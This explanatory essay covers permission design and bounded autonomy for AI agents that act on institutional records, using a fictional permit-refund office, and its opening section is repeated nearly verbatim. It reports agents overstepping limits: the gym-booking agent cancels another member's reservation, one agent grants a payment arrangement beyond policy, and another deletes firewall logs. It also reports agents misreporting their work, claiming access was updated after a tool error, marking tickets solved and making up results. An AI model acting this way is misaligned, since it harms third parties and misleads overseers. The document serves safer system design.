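# Bounded autonomy and permission design for AI agents in institutional processes

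## From writing text to acting on an institution's records

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by using software tools. The tools are ordinary programs for tasks such as searching a database, editing a record, sending an email or ordering a bank transfer. Many companies and public bodies first used language models to draft and summarise text for their staff. Some now connect models to the systems that hold their case files and make their payments, so a model's mistake can move money before any employee has seen it. One response to that risk is bounded autonomy, which lets an agent choose and act without asking, within limits that software outside the model enforces. Permission design means setting those limits, including which records an agent may open or change, how much it may spend, and whom it may write to.

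The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on the definition of an agent, but lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, toward a goal set by a user. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that work for longer and with little supervision. For an institution, the label matters less than what the model is connected to. The same model can have read-only access to a database in one office and write access in another, and only in the second could it wrongly change the records.

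### How a tool call changes a record

A language model by itself only produces output for other software to use. It can act only by making a tool call, a structured request that makes other software read, change, pay or send something. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The institution's program sends the model the case and a list of tools, with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The program runs the operation and returns the result, and the model either requests another tool or finishes with an answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this loop, and its examples of tools a developer might offer include one that issues refunds for lost orders.

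The running example is a fictional city permit office whose agent handles claims for permit fee refunds. The agent reads each application, identifies the payer, decides whether the fee rule grants a refund, amends the permit record, pays any refund due, and sends the decision. In this example, all figures are invented. The agent handles 10,000 cases a year, and the mean refund is €80.

At the payment step, the model outputs a few words of structured text giving the name of the refund tool, a case number, a bank account and the amount. No money moves until the office's program passes those values to the payment system, which then transfers €80 from the city's account. The office can place a check between the request and its execution, so limits on an agent need not depend on the model behaving well.

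Some arrangements leave less opportunity to check an agent's request before it is carried out. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's program usually receives the result only after the operation is complete. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, but a request to click at a certain spot on a screen gives a checking program much less information than a request to refund case 4,117.

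OpenAI offers a strict mode that holds the model's arguments to the declared format, but a correctly formatted bank account number can still belong to the wrong person. In its documentation, OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the program already knows. In its refund example, the program supplies the order number from an earlier step, and the model supplies nothing. A permit office could supply the case number in the same way, so that the model could not name the wrong case.

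### The drafted letter and the issued refund

When reading an application, the model might mistake the architect who filed the form for the person who paid the fee. If the office uses the model only for drafting, the model writes a letter to the architect. A clerk must still open the permit record, enter the refund, order the transfer and post the letter, and may notice at any of these steps that the receipt has another name on it. If the office has given an agent the tools to finish the case, the same mistake leads the agent to amend the record, transfer €80 to the architect's account and send the decision to the wrong person.

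The model is equally good in both offices, but in the second its output takes effect without anyone else acting. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for New South Wales government agencies, similarly distinguishes three kinds of automation. A fixed script breaks when the rules change, and staff have to repair it; a chat assistant gives wrong answers if nobody checks them; an agent takes incorrect actions or runs up unexpected costs if its guardrails fail.

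There are steps in between. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, set out five levels of what a system can affect:

1. It drafts and summarises from text that someone supplies.
2. It also uses safe local tools, such as a program that flags missing fields in a form.
3. It reads external sources but cannot change them.
4. It writes things that staff can cheaply amend, such as a pending case note.
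5. It makes final submissions, updates authoritative records or pays.

The drafted refund letter is at the first level and the issued refund is at the fifth. The permit office could also stop at the fourth level, where the agent enters each refund as pending and a clerk releases it.

An action's place on this scale depends on its setting. In one worked example, Safin and Balta put sending an email at the fourth level, partly because its human recipient could catch a misdirected item. A refund decision goes to a member of the public, who may take it at face value and act on it. I would hesitate to call sending one easy to undo, even though the software operation is the same.

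## From writing text to acting on an institution's records

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by using software tools. These are ordinary programs that do things like search a database, edit a record, send an email or order a bank transfer. Many companies and public bodies first used language models to draft and summarise text for their staff. Some now connect models to the systems that hold their case files and make their payments, so a model's mistake can move money before any employee sees it. One response to that risk is bounded autonomy, which lets an agent choose and act without asking, within limits that software outside the model enforces. Permission design means setting those limits, including which records an agent may open or change, how much it may spend, and whom it may contact.

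The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on what an agent is but lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that work for longer and with little supervision. For an institution, the label matters less than the access it gives the model. If one office gives a model read-only access to a database and another gives the same model write access, only the second office runs the risk that the model will change records wrongly.

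### How a tool call changes a record

A language model by itself only produces output for people or other software to use. To act, it needs a tool call, a structured request that makes other software read, change, pay or send something. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The institution's program sends the model the case and a list of tools, with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model either requests another tool or finishes with an answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this loop, and its example tools include one that issues refunds for lost orders.

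The running example also involves refunds, and the office and all figures in it are invented. A city permit office uses an agent to handle claims for the return of permit fees. The agent reads an application, identifies the payer, decides whether the fee rule grants a refund, amends the permit record, pays any refund due, and sends the decision. It handles 10,000 cases a year, and the mean refund is €80.

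At the payment step, the model outputs a few words of structured text giving the name of the refund tool, a case number, a bank account and the amount. No money moves until the office's program passes those values to the payment system, which then sends €80 from the city's account. The office can place a check between the request and its execution, so limits on an agent need not depend on the model's good behaviour.

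Some arrangements make an agent's requests harder to check before they are carried out. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's program usually sees the result only after they have run. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, and a request to click at a certain spot on a screen gives a checking program much less information than a request to refund case 4,117.

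OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's arguments match the declared format, but a correctly formatted bank account number can still belong to the wrong person. OpenAI also advises developers in its documentation not to have the model fill in values the program already knows. In its example, again a refund, the program supplies the order number from an earlier step, so the model doesn't have to fill in anything. A permit office could supply the case number the same way, so that the model couldn't enter the wrong one.

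### The drafted letter and the issued refund

Suppose a model misreads a refund application and takes the architect who filed the form for the person who paid the fee. If the office uses the model only for drafting, it produces a letter addressed to the architect. A clerk must still open the permit record, enter the refund, order the transfer and post the letter, and may notice at any of these steps that the receipt carries another name. If an agent has the tools to finish the case, the same misreading leads it to amend the record, transfer €80 to the architect and send the decision to the wrong person.

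The model is equally good in both offices, but in the second its output takes effect without anyone else acting on it. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for New South Wales government agencies, distinguishes tools in a similar way, according to how they fail. A fixed script breaks when the rules change, and staff have to repair it. A chat assistant's wrong answers get through if nobody checks them. An agent takes incorrect actions or runs up unexpected costs if its guardrails fail.

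There are steps in between. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, set out five levels of what a system can affect:

1. It drafts and summarises from text that someone supplies.
2. It also uses safe local tools, such as a program that flags missing fields in a form.
3. It reads external sources but cannot change them.
4. It writes things that staff can cheaply amend, such as a pending case note.
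5. It makes final submissions, updates authoritative records or pays.

Drafting the refund letter is at the first level, and issuing the refund is at the fifth. The permit office could also stop at the fourth level by having an agent enter each refund as pending and a clerk release it.

Where an action belongs on this scale depends on its setting. Safin and Balta describe an agent that emails incoming documents to the responsible unit of a public body. They put that email at the fourth level and rely on the human recipients to correct errors. An agent that emails a refund decision to a member of the public performs the same software operation, but a mistake is much harder to reverse because the recipient may take the decision at face value and act on it.

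### Principals, permissions and reach

The vocabulary for such limits is older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described how a computer with many users could enforce an organisation's structure of authority. It defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which is "thus the unit of accountability". In an institution, the principal is the person, office or agent on whose authority an action takes place. A permission is a technical grant that lets an identity, such as a user account, perform a given action on a given resource. For example, permission to read a file does not include permission to write to it.

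In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the list of everyone who holds a reservation. The airline limits the agent's account in this way so that the right level of management decides how to respond when the police request a passenger list.

The same paper sets out the principle of least privilege, under which an identity holds only the permissions its current task needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given permission. The permit office's agent needs to read refund applications and fee receipts, change the refund entry in a permit record, pay from the refund account and write to applicants. It does not need access to building plans or staff files, or the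 power to grant permits.

An agent's tools and permissions determine its reach, meaning what it can read, change, spend or send. Safin and Balta call this agency, while IMDA and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) call it the action space. Reach is distinct from autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. An agent that reads permit files all night and flags odd ones has much more autonomy, but a narrower reach, than one that can pay refunds but waits for a clerk each time.

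Safin and Balta argue that regulated institutions cannot set an agent's autonomy and its reach independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its reach has to shrink to what the model handles reliably. Their argument is plausible, but they support it with reasoning and a sketch of qualitative curves rather than measurements.

### Able, permitted, authorised

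MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology, reported that Jennifer Franks of the US Government Accountability Office asks agencies testing agents three questions: "Can it? Should it? May it?" Her last question covers both an agent's authority and its security controls. One can be in place without the other, so it is useful to consider them separately for an agent that handles records.

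An agent is able to take an action if its model and tools can produce it. It has technical permission if its identity holds the necessary grant. It is authorised if the institution's rules give its principal the power to take that action in that case. Suppose the permit agent's account can pay up to €500 to any bank account, but the fee rule allows refunds only to whoever paid the fee. The agent is able to send a refund to an architect who didn't pay the fee, and the payment system will accept the payment, but nobody in the city has the authority to make it.

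Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of an unauthorised action already allowed for this gap. Such an action goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, but only "possibly" against the constraints that the system enforces. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) reports a practical example. In its design, the model interprets a request and proposes an action, while the business application keeps control of permissions, validation and execution. Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios with the full system and again with safety layers switched off. Without those layers, the application's own permission and scope checks still stopped most violations, but they allowed two changes to the wrong record because the user had permission to make such changes and the request was well formed. The full system produced no unsafe action and completed 23 of the 25 tasks, compared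 with 17 without the layers. The trials were few and run by the system's designers, so they give no useful estimate of how often such errors occur, but they do show that a permission check can work correctly and still allow a wrong action.

The opposite mismatch usually does less harm. If the agent's permission to pay lapses while the applicant is still entitled to the money, the refund is delayed until someone renews the permission.

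### What the errors cost

A piece of bookkeeping, made up for this example like the office itself, helps to keep the controls apart:

**expected loss = N × p × m × L × (1 − r)**

Here N is the number of actions in a year, p the chance that one is wrong, m the chance that the error is missed before it takes effect, L the loss from an error that does take effect, and r the share of that loss which the office recovers. Count each refund case as one action. (A case has several steps and errors multiply over them, so p for the whole case is higher than for a typical step.)

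Let p be 0.06, m 0.5, L €80 and r 0.75. Of 10,000 cases, 600 go wrong and 300 of those errors take effect. They cost €24,000. The office recovers three quarters of that, so it loses €6,000 a year.

The model's error rate is 6% whether it drafts a letter or issues a refund, but the two cases differ in m, the share of errors that go uncaught. If the agent pays refunds with no check, m is 1 and the loss is €12,000. If a clerk checks every draft and catches nine errors in ten, m is 0.1 and the loss falls to €1,200.

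| Factor | Permit office | Controls that change it |
|---|---|---|
| N, number of actions | 10,000 | Legal limits on delegation and narrow permissions take some actions away from the agent; safe retries prevent a second payment on the same case; revoking access stops further actions |
| p, chance of error | 0.06 | Limits on untrusted input; values that the program supplies in place of the model |
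| m, chance that the error is missed | 0.5 | Automatic checks on each action; human approval, which an office can add or remove as the agent's record worsens or improves |
| L, loss per error | €80 | Caps on the amount an agent can pay |
| r, share recovered | 0.75 | Ways to undo an action or reclaim a payment; logs that let staff find the error |

Because the factors multiply, an office can work on whichever is easiest to change. Raising r from 0.75 to 0.875 has the same effect as halving the model's error rate. In IMDA's framework, the risk of an agent's actions depends on their scope (roughly N and L), their reversibility (roughly r) and the agent's autonomy (roughly m). The numbers are hard to estimate because an office only knows about the errors it has found. Without regular checks on a sample of finished cases, its estimates of p and m will probably be too low.

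The €6,000 is also an average over years, and two offices with the same average can have very different yearly losses. If errors in one office strike cases independently, the number that take effect will typically differ from 300 by about 17, and the yearly loss will differ from €6,000 by about €340. In the other office, all errors might have a single cause. Each year there is a 6% chance that the agent misreads a new fee rule and gets every case wrong, and a 50% chance that the checks then miss all the errors. The average loss is still €6,000 a year, but it comes from losing €200,000 in three years out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

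Real offices fall between these extremes. But one model with one set of instructions handles every case, so its errors are likely to be more alike than those of ten clerks. Adding agents may not help. Digital NSW warns that other agents can copy one agent's mistake or accept it without question.

The calculation leaves out some harms. When the agent wrongly refuses an €80 refund, the applicant loses the money and the office keeps it. When it sends a decision to the architect, the office can reclaim the money but cannot undo the disclosure of the payer's information. A wrongly amended permit record can mislead an inspector months later. People may also object to the procedure itself. Diebel and colleagues (2025), cited by Safin and Balta, found that people perceive fully delegated AI decisions as less fair than decisions in which a human is involved, and that this erodes their trust in the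 responsible official. An office could assign a monetary value to each of these harms and add it to L, but the figures would be largely guesses. It is safer to list the harms by type of action before deciding which actions the agent may take alone.

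## Splitting a task and taking small decisions

In the permit office's loss calculation, p is the chance that the agent gets a case wrong. But a case has several steps, and in most of them the agent makes small choices that its instructions don't cover.

### From a goal to a series of steps

An office can fix the order of the steps in ordinary code and call the model only for steps that involve reading or writing text. It can also give the model a goal, such as settling a claim, and let it choose the steps. In that case, the office's program adds each tool's result to the text the model has already received, and the model uses all of that text to choose its next step. A wrong name that enters at the second step is still in the text at the fifth, and it looks no different from a correct one.

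Many workflows mix fixed steps with steps left to the model. Aalto University's *Multi-Step Workflows and Bounded Autonomy*, teaching material for programmers, describes an assistant that reads a bug report, looks up related reports and drafts a reply. The lookup is deterministic, meaning the same query on the same data always gives the same result, but the model may write a different draft each time. Aalto University advises designers to decide in advance which steps are deterministic, which can fail, and where the workflow should stop and ask for help.

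The permit agent's work on a refund has six steps, and each one leaves something open.

| Step | What the agent passes on | A choice the instructions may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Names, dates, amount claimed | Whether a blurred receipt proves payment |
| Identify the payer | One payer record | Which of two people with the same name paid |
| Apply the fee rule | Grant or refuse, and the amount | Whether an exception for withdrawn projects applies |
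| Amend the permit record | A new refund entry | Whether to close the case now or after the payment clears |
| Pay | A payment reference | Which account to use if the payer has two |
| Send the decision | A letter | Whether the architect should get a copy |

An agent can also create a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own instructions and tools, to do part of the work. The main agent writes those instructions and usually gets back a short result rather than everything the sub-agent read. If the permit agent asks for "the applicant's bank account" when it needs the payer's, the sub-agent can follow the request exactly and return the account number of the architect, who is the applicant. The main agent could not tell from that number that it had asked for the wrong account.

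### Decisions nobody wrote down

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 customer-service and office-support tasks at fictional companies, and published transcripts of some failed runs. In one, a customer asks for an update on her ticket about a missing parcel. The agent searches for the ticket by her email address and finds nothing. Rather than conclude that no ticket exists, it searches again by her user number, which is how the ticket system identifies people, and finds it. It tells her the status, and she thanks it. Company policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated. It did not, so the run failed, though the customer had no way of noticing the omission.

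In another transcript, a $745 kitchen mixer was 15 days overdue and stuck with the carrier. The retailer's policy on late deliveries offers some customers a discount and others only information, depending on a category in the customer's profile. The agent found the right category and refused compensation. It then marked the ticket as solved, although the mixer was still missing and the policy required the ticket to stay on hold. In a third run, a car insurer's customer asked for more time to make a $210 payment. The agent granted an arrangement that exceeded the insurer's limit, and the billing tool accepted it.

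Clerks face the same questions, but an unsure clerk can ask a colleague or remember how the office handled the last such case. The agent has only its instructions and whatever its tools return, and it might not stop to ask. Permission checks don't help if the agent is allowed to edit both records it is choosing between. The law may also reserve some of these choices for an official.

An agent can miss a step and still produce a correct final record. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated businesses, therefore scores procedure separately from outcome. In its example, an agent correctly processes a return but never gets the customer's explicit confirmation.

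### The gym booking

Instructions also leave out most of the things an agent should not do. In August 2026, Australian media reported that Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, had asked an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He was using OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work as an agent, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent found that the gym's booking software had inadequate authorisation controls and would let it book classes well outside the permitted period.

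Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's reservation by trying it on the person in first place. The cancellation went through, and Bird moved up to third. He told the agent to undo it. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes messages in which the agent replied that it couldn't add the person back.

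In a notice on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, linked the agent's behaviour to specification gaming. This is when an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Bird wanted a higher place on the list, and there are many ways to get one. Most people would never consider removing whoever is in front, so they don't think to forbid it. Engadget made a similar point, asking whether Bird was supposed to request a class booking without hacking or removing anyone from the list.

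Better instructions would therefore have been a weak safeguard. The gym's software could have prevented the harm by refusing to let one member cancel another's place. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk. The danger came from what the agent could reach through the booking system. The notice's advice to have a person review actions that affect third-party services or other users fits the case better.

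The evidence for this case is largely Bird's own account and the agent's messages, and reports differ on what he asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while The Indian Express reports that he asked only whether he could be moved. If the second version is correct, the agent also treated a question as an instruction. One incident is not enough to estimate how often agents do such things.

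The person who lost most was the member at the top of the list, who had not delegated anything to an agent. Bird could accept the risk of a bad booking for himself but not for a stranger, who may never have learned why the place had gone. A public office is in the same position whenever its agent handles someone's claim. If the permit office tells its agent to clear the refund backlog, the agent might close every claim with a missing document as abandoned. The office's statistics would improve, but applicants who were entitled to €80 would get nothing.

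### Six steps at 99%

The gym agent did what it set out to do at each step. More ordinary errors, such as a misread date or a mistyped amount, can enter at any step, so longer cases have more of them. If the permit agent gets each of its six steps right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a faultless case is

**0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941**

About 585 of the year's 10,000 cases then contain an error, close to the 6% assumed in the loss calculation. With 20 steps instead of six, about 1,820 would. To get 99% of six-step cases right, the agent would need to get about 99.83% of steps right, or make one error in roughly 600.

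Errors are independent if an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors often cluster, because a bad scan or an unusual claim causes trouble at several steps. The agent takes 60,000 steps a year and makes about 600 errors. If the errors are independent, 585 cases are affected, because a few cases have two errors. If every affected case had errors at all six steps, only 100 cases would be affected. Assuming independence can therefore overestimate the number of affected cases when errors cluster within cases.

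Errors can also cluster across cases, as when the agent misreads a fee rule. If it misread the rule for all 585 claims from withdrawn projects and made no other mistakes, the number of faulty cases would be the same as before, but every applicant who withdrew a project would get the wrong decision. Running each claim twice and comparing the answers would expose many scattered errors, but it would miss a misread rule because both runs would give the same wrong answer.

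A later step can also catch an earlier mistake. If the agent has mistaken the architect for the payer, the bank may reject the transfer because the account holder's name doesn't match, and the agent can go back to the receipt. If later steps caught and corrected 40% of the 585 faulty cases, 351 would remain.

How much this helps depends on what the agent does with an error message. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs into four categories. On average across 14 models, about 80% fell into the category where the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. They assigned any run with such a problem to this category first, so the figure doesn't show that the problem caused all of those failures. In one run, a newly promoted bank employee asked for write access to an internal system. The tool returned an error because he already had read-only access.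 The agent should have revoked the old access before granting the new one, but it told him that it had updated his access and ended the conversation.

When several agents share a task, the one that receives a bad result may know even less about how it arose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical system with separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution. A small flaw in how the system coordinates them makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand each other ambiguous subtasks. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then make up results, which later agents accept as true. Aalto University lists a cap on tool calls among its common guardrails. A cap might stop the repeated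 replanning, but the system would still need a way to check a result before the next agent uses it.

### Scores over repeated runs

Testers can measure some of this by giving an agent the same task many times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that benchmarks for agents that operate computers mainly report success in single runs. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model. The tasks cover retail, travel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a digital bank and a consultancy. A second language model plays the customer and supplies further facts when the agent asks. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing records. After each run, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure.

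The table shows four of the models: Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Kimi-K3 from Moonshot AI.

| Model | Average success in a single run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (48%) | 106 (21%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25%) | 45 (9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (46%) | 147 (29%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13%) | 31 (6%) |

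Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude Opus 5 passed nearly twice as many tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 and is also far more consistent. (The headline figures for success in all 20 runs, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3, are estimates that give some credit for tasks passed in most runs, so they can be higher than these counts.)

These results also show that the errors are far from independent. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task in every run, its chance of passing a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. It would probably not have done this on any of the 507 tasks, yet it did so on 241. Most of its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, including 106 that it failed every time.

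An office also cannot easily tell a failed run from a successful one. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had called a tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. The database comparison found an unintended extra change in 43% of the failures. An office that relied on the agent's closing message would have accepted many of these cases as finished.

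The benchmark is easier than real office work in some respects. The simulated customer cooperates, keeps to one goal and has instructions not to invent facts. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes, and for 477 of the 507 tasks they did not check what the agent told the customer. However, an office could adapt its tools and instructions to its own cases, which might raise the scores. The 66.5% is therefore not a forecast for permit refunds. The differences in consistency between models with similar averages are more informative, because all the models faced the same tasks under the same conditions.

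Repeating an identical task is also less demanding than handling a year's variety of similar ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 33 types of task in ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage internal requests. Each type had ten versions, which applied the same operation to different records and field values. With each of the four models tested, an agent using predefined tools failed at least one version of every type. It got at least one version right for 33% to 55% of the types, depending on the model. The paper argues against this design and in favor of agents that work through a command line.

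*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. The model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in all three attempts on 31% of the 48 tasks labelled "go", and in at least one attempt on 54%. It failed every attempt on the 18 tasks labelled "divert".

### Right half the time

Suppose two agents each settle half of the permit office's refund claims correctly. One is always right about withdrawn projects and always wrong about overpayments. Once the office discovers this, it can send overpayment claims to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. The other agent is right about a random half of each kind, so the office would have to check every claim, and the same claim could be approved one day and denied the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust, and that an agent is harder to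 audit for compliance when it takes different steps each time.

The research organisation METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects that METR does not analyse how results vary across repeated runs. The time horizon therefore cannot distinguish a model with a consistent strategy from one that succeeds fully on some runs and fails catastrophically on others. An office also needs to know how bad the failures are, which a success rate does not measure. Two agents at the permit office might each fail on half the refund claims, but one leaves those claims untouched for a clerk to finish while the other pays the wrong people.

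Repeated attempts can make a model look much better. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once in 20 runs. That figure is useful in programming, where a developer can run tests on 20 attempts and keep one that passes. A permit office usually has no such test for who paid a fee, because that is what it asked the agent to find out. Li and colleagues also reset the database before every attempt, whereas in the office a wrong first attempt may already have sent €80 to the architect.

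## Giving an agent its own identity and limited permissions

An office can limit which records and how much money its agent's mistakes could affect, even though it can't predict which cases the agent will get wrong. To enforce those limits, the systems that hold the records and the money must be able to identify which agent is making a request, on whose behalf, and for which case.

### One refund request, from login to database

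Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the requester may do what is asked. A program usually sends a token with its request, which is a short piece of data that an identity service signs and issues. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for tokens, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

Suppose a clerk asks the permit agent to settle claim 4,117, for the return of an €80 fee.

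1. The clerk logs in, and the city's identity service checks her password and a code from her phone.
2. The agent's program proves its own identity with a private key that no other program holds.
3. The identity service issues a token that names both the clerk and the agent. The token works only at the payment system, for one refund of up to €80 on claim 4,117, and expires after ten minutes.
4. The model requests the refund tool. The office's program attaches the token to the request, so the model never handles it.
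5. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time, and whether the token covers this action, claim and amount.
6. The payment system pays the refund, updates its database and writes both names to the audit log, a protected record of who did what and on whose authority.

Many payment systems make every database change through their own account, whoever asked for it. Unless the payment system also records which clerk and which agent were involved, nobody can identify them from the database later.

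In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn about bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets hold of them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an OAuth extension, makes the sender also prove that it holds a specific private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces broad permission labels such as "refunds" with details such as the claim and the amount.

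These protections all depend on the key that signs the tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. A shorter expiry time wouldn't have stopped the attack, because anyone with the key can keep making new tokens.

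### Whose login the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's password or a service account that other programs already use.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Name in the audit log | Cutting off the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk's login | Everything the clerk can reach | The clerk | Also locks out the clerk |
| A service account that several agents share | Everything that any of them needs | The shared account | Also stops the other agents |
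| Its own identity, with authority from a clerk | Only what both the clerk and the agent may do | The clerk and the agent | The clerk can keep working |

According to NIST, people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials. If a clerk does this, an auditor who finds a wrong refund under her name can't tell whether she or the agent made it. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

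In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes agents' work for the business from their work for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it acts only under its own identity. It may read the queue but change only labels and routing. An agent that alters computer infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so each request should carry both the agent's identity and the engineer's.

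The permit agent does both kinds of work. When a clerk gives it a claim, the token names her. When it works through the queue at night, no clerk has made a request, so the office has to name a principal in advance, such as the head of the refunds unit. The agent should then get only the authority it needs to settle the claims in the queue, not all the authority the head of the unit has.

An office can also keep credentials away from the agent by using a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and other systems and attaches a credential to each outgoing request. But if the proxy did this for any request, a hijacked agent could still use the credentials. Thakker therefore wants the proxy to have a list of permitted destinations and to identify each agent separately.

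### What the clerk, the agent and the task each allow

The token for claim 4,117 gives the agent less power than the clerk has, and less than the agent may have in other cases. It follows the rule

**effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions**

where the sign ∩, for intersection, keeps only what all three allow. For amounts, this means the smallest limit applies. If the clerk may refund up to €1,000, the agent up to €500 and the claim is for €80, the limit is €80. The clerk may open building plans, but the agent may not, so it can't open them on her behalf.

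The rule also covers users who have fewer permissions than the agent. Suppose a trainee who may read claims but not pay them asks the agent for a refund. A payment system that checks only the agent's permissions would pay it. The agent would then be a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer permissions gets to act for them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give an example in their May 2026 guidance. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A check on the employee's permissions would have stopped the deletion, but it would not have stopped a dishonest administrator who had the right to delete logs.

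The office's program should set the task's limits, taking the amount from the receipts ledger. If the model set them and misread €80 as €800, the limit would rise with the error. For claim 4,117, the permissions might look like this:

| Resource | Action | Amount | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Read | This claim only | When the case closes, or after one hour |
| Fee receipts | Read | Receipts for this permit | When the case closes, or after one hour |
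| Permit record | Change the refund entry | One entry | When the case closes, or after one hour |
| Refund account | Pay the registered payee | One payment, up to €80 | Ten minutes |
| Outgoing post | Send the decision to the payer | One letter | Ten minutes |
| Payee register, building plans, staff files | None | None | Not applicable |

Some of these limits prevent ordinary mistakes. The agent can no longer pay the architect by accident, unless the payee register is wrong. The limits matter even more if someone steals a credential. If the agent held a key that was valid for a year and could pay up to €500 to any account, a thief making one payment a minute could take €30,000 an hour until somebody noticed. With the token for claim 4,117, the thief could make at most one €80 payment, to the person the city owed.

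### Roles, attributes and stale decisions

Under role-based access control, an office attaches permissions to a role, such as "refund handler", and every identity with that role gets all of them. Under attribute-based access control, the office writes rules that allow or deny a request based on facts about it, such as the amount, the time and the state of the case. A role can let the agent pay from the refund account, but the office needs attributes to let it pay only while claim 4,117 is open and only up to the fee received.

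Roles work badly when the relevant facts keep changing. MeriTalk's *DISA Seeks Enterprise ICAM Prototype to Close Security, Audit Gaps* reports that the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) wants to replace a system whose broad roles can't account for changes in a user's clearance or training. An attribute rule, though, will enforce the wrong limit if the receipts ledger has the wrong fee, and a manager may find it hard to predict what 40 rules will allow in combination. The permit office could use a role to set the outer limits of the agent's access and attributes to narrow them for each claim.

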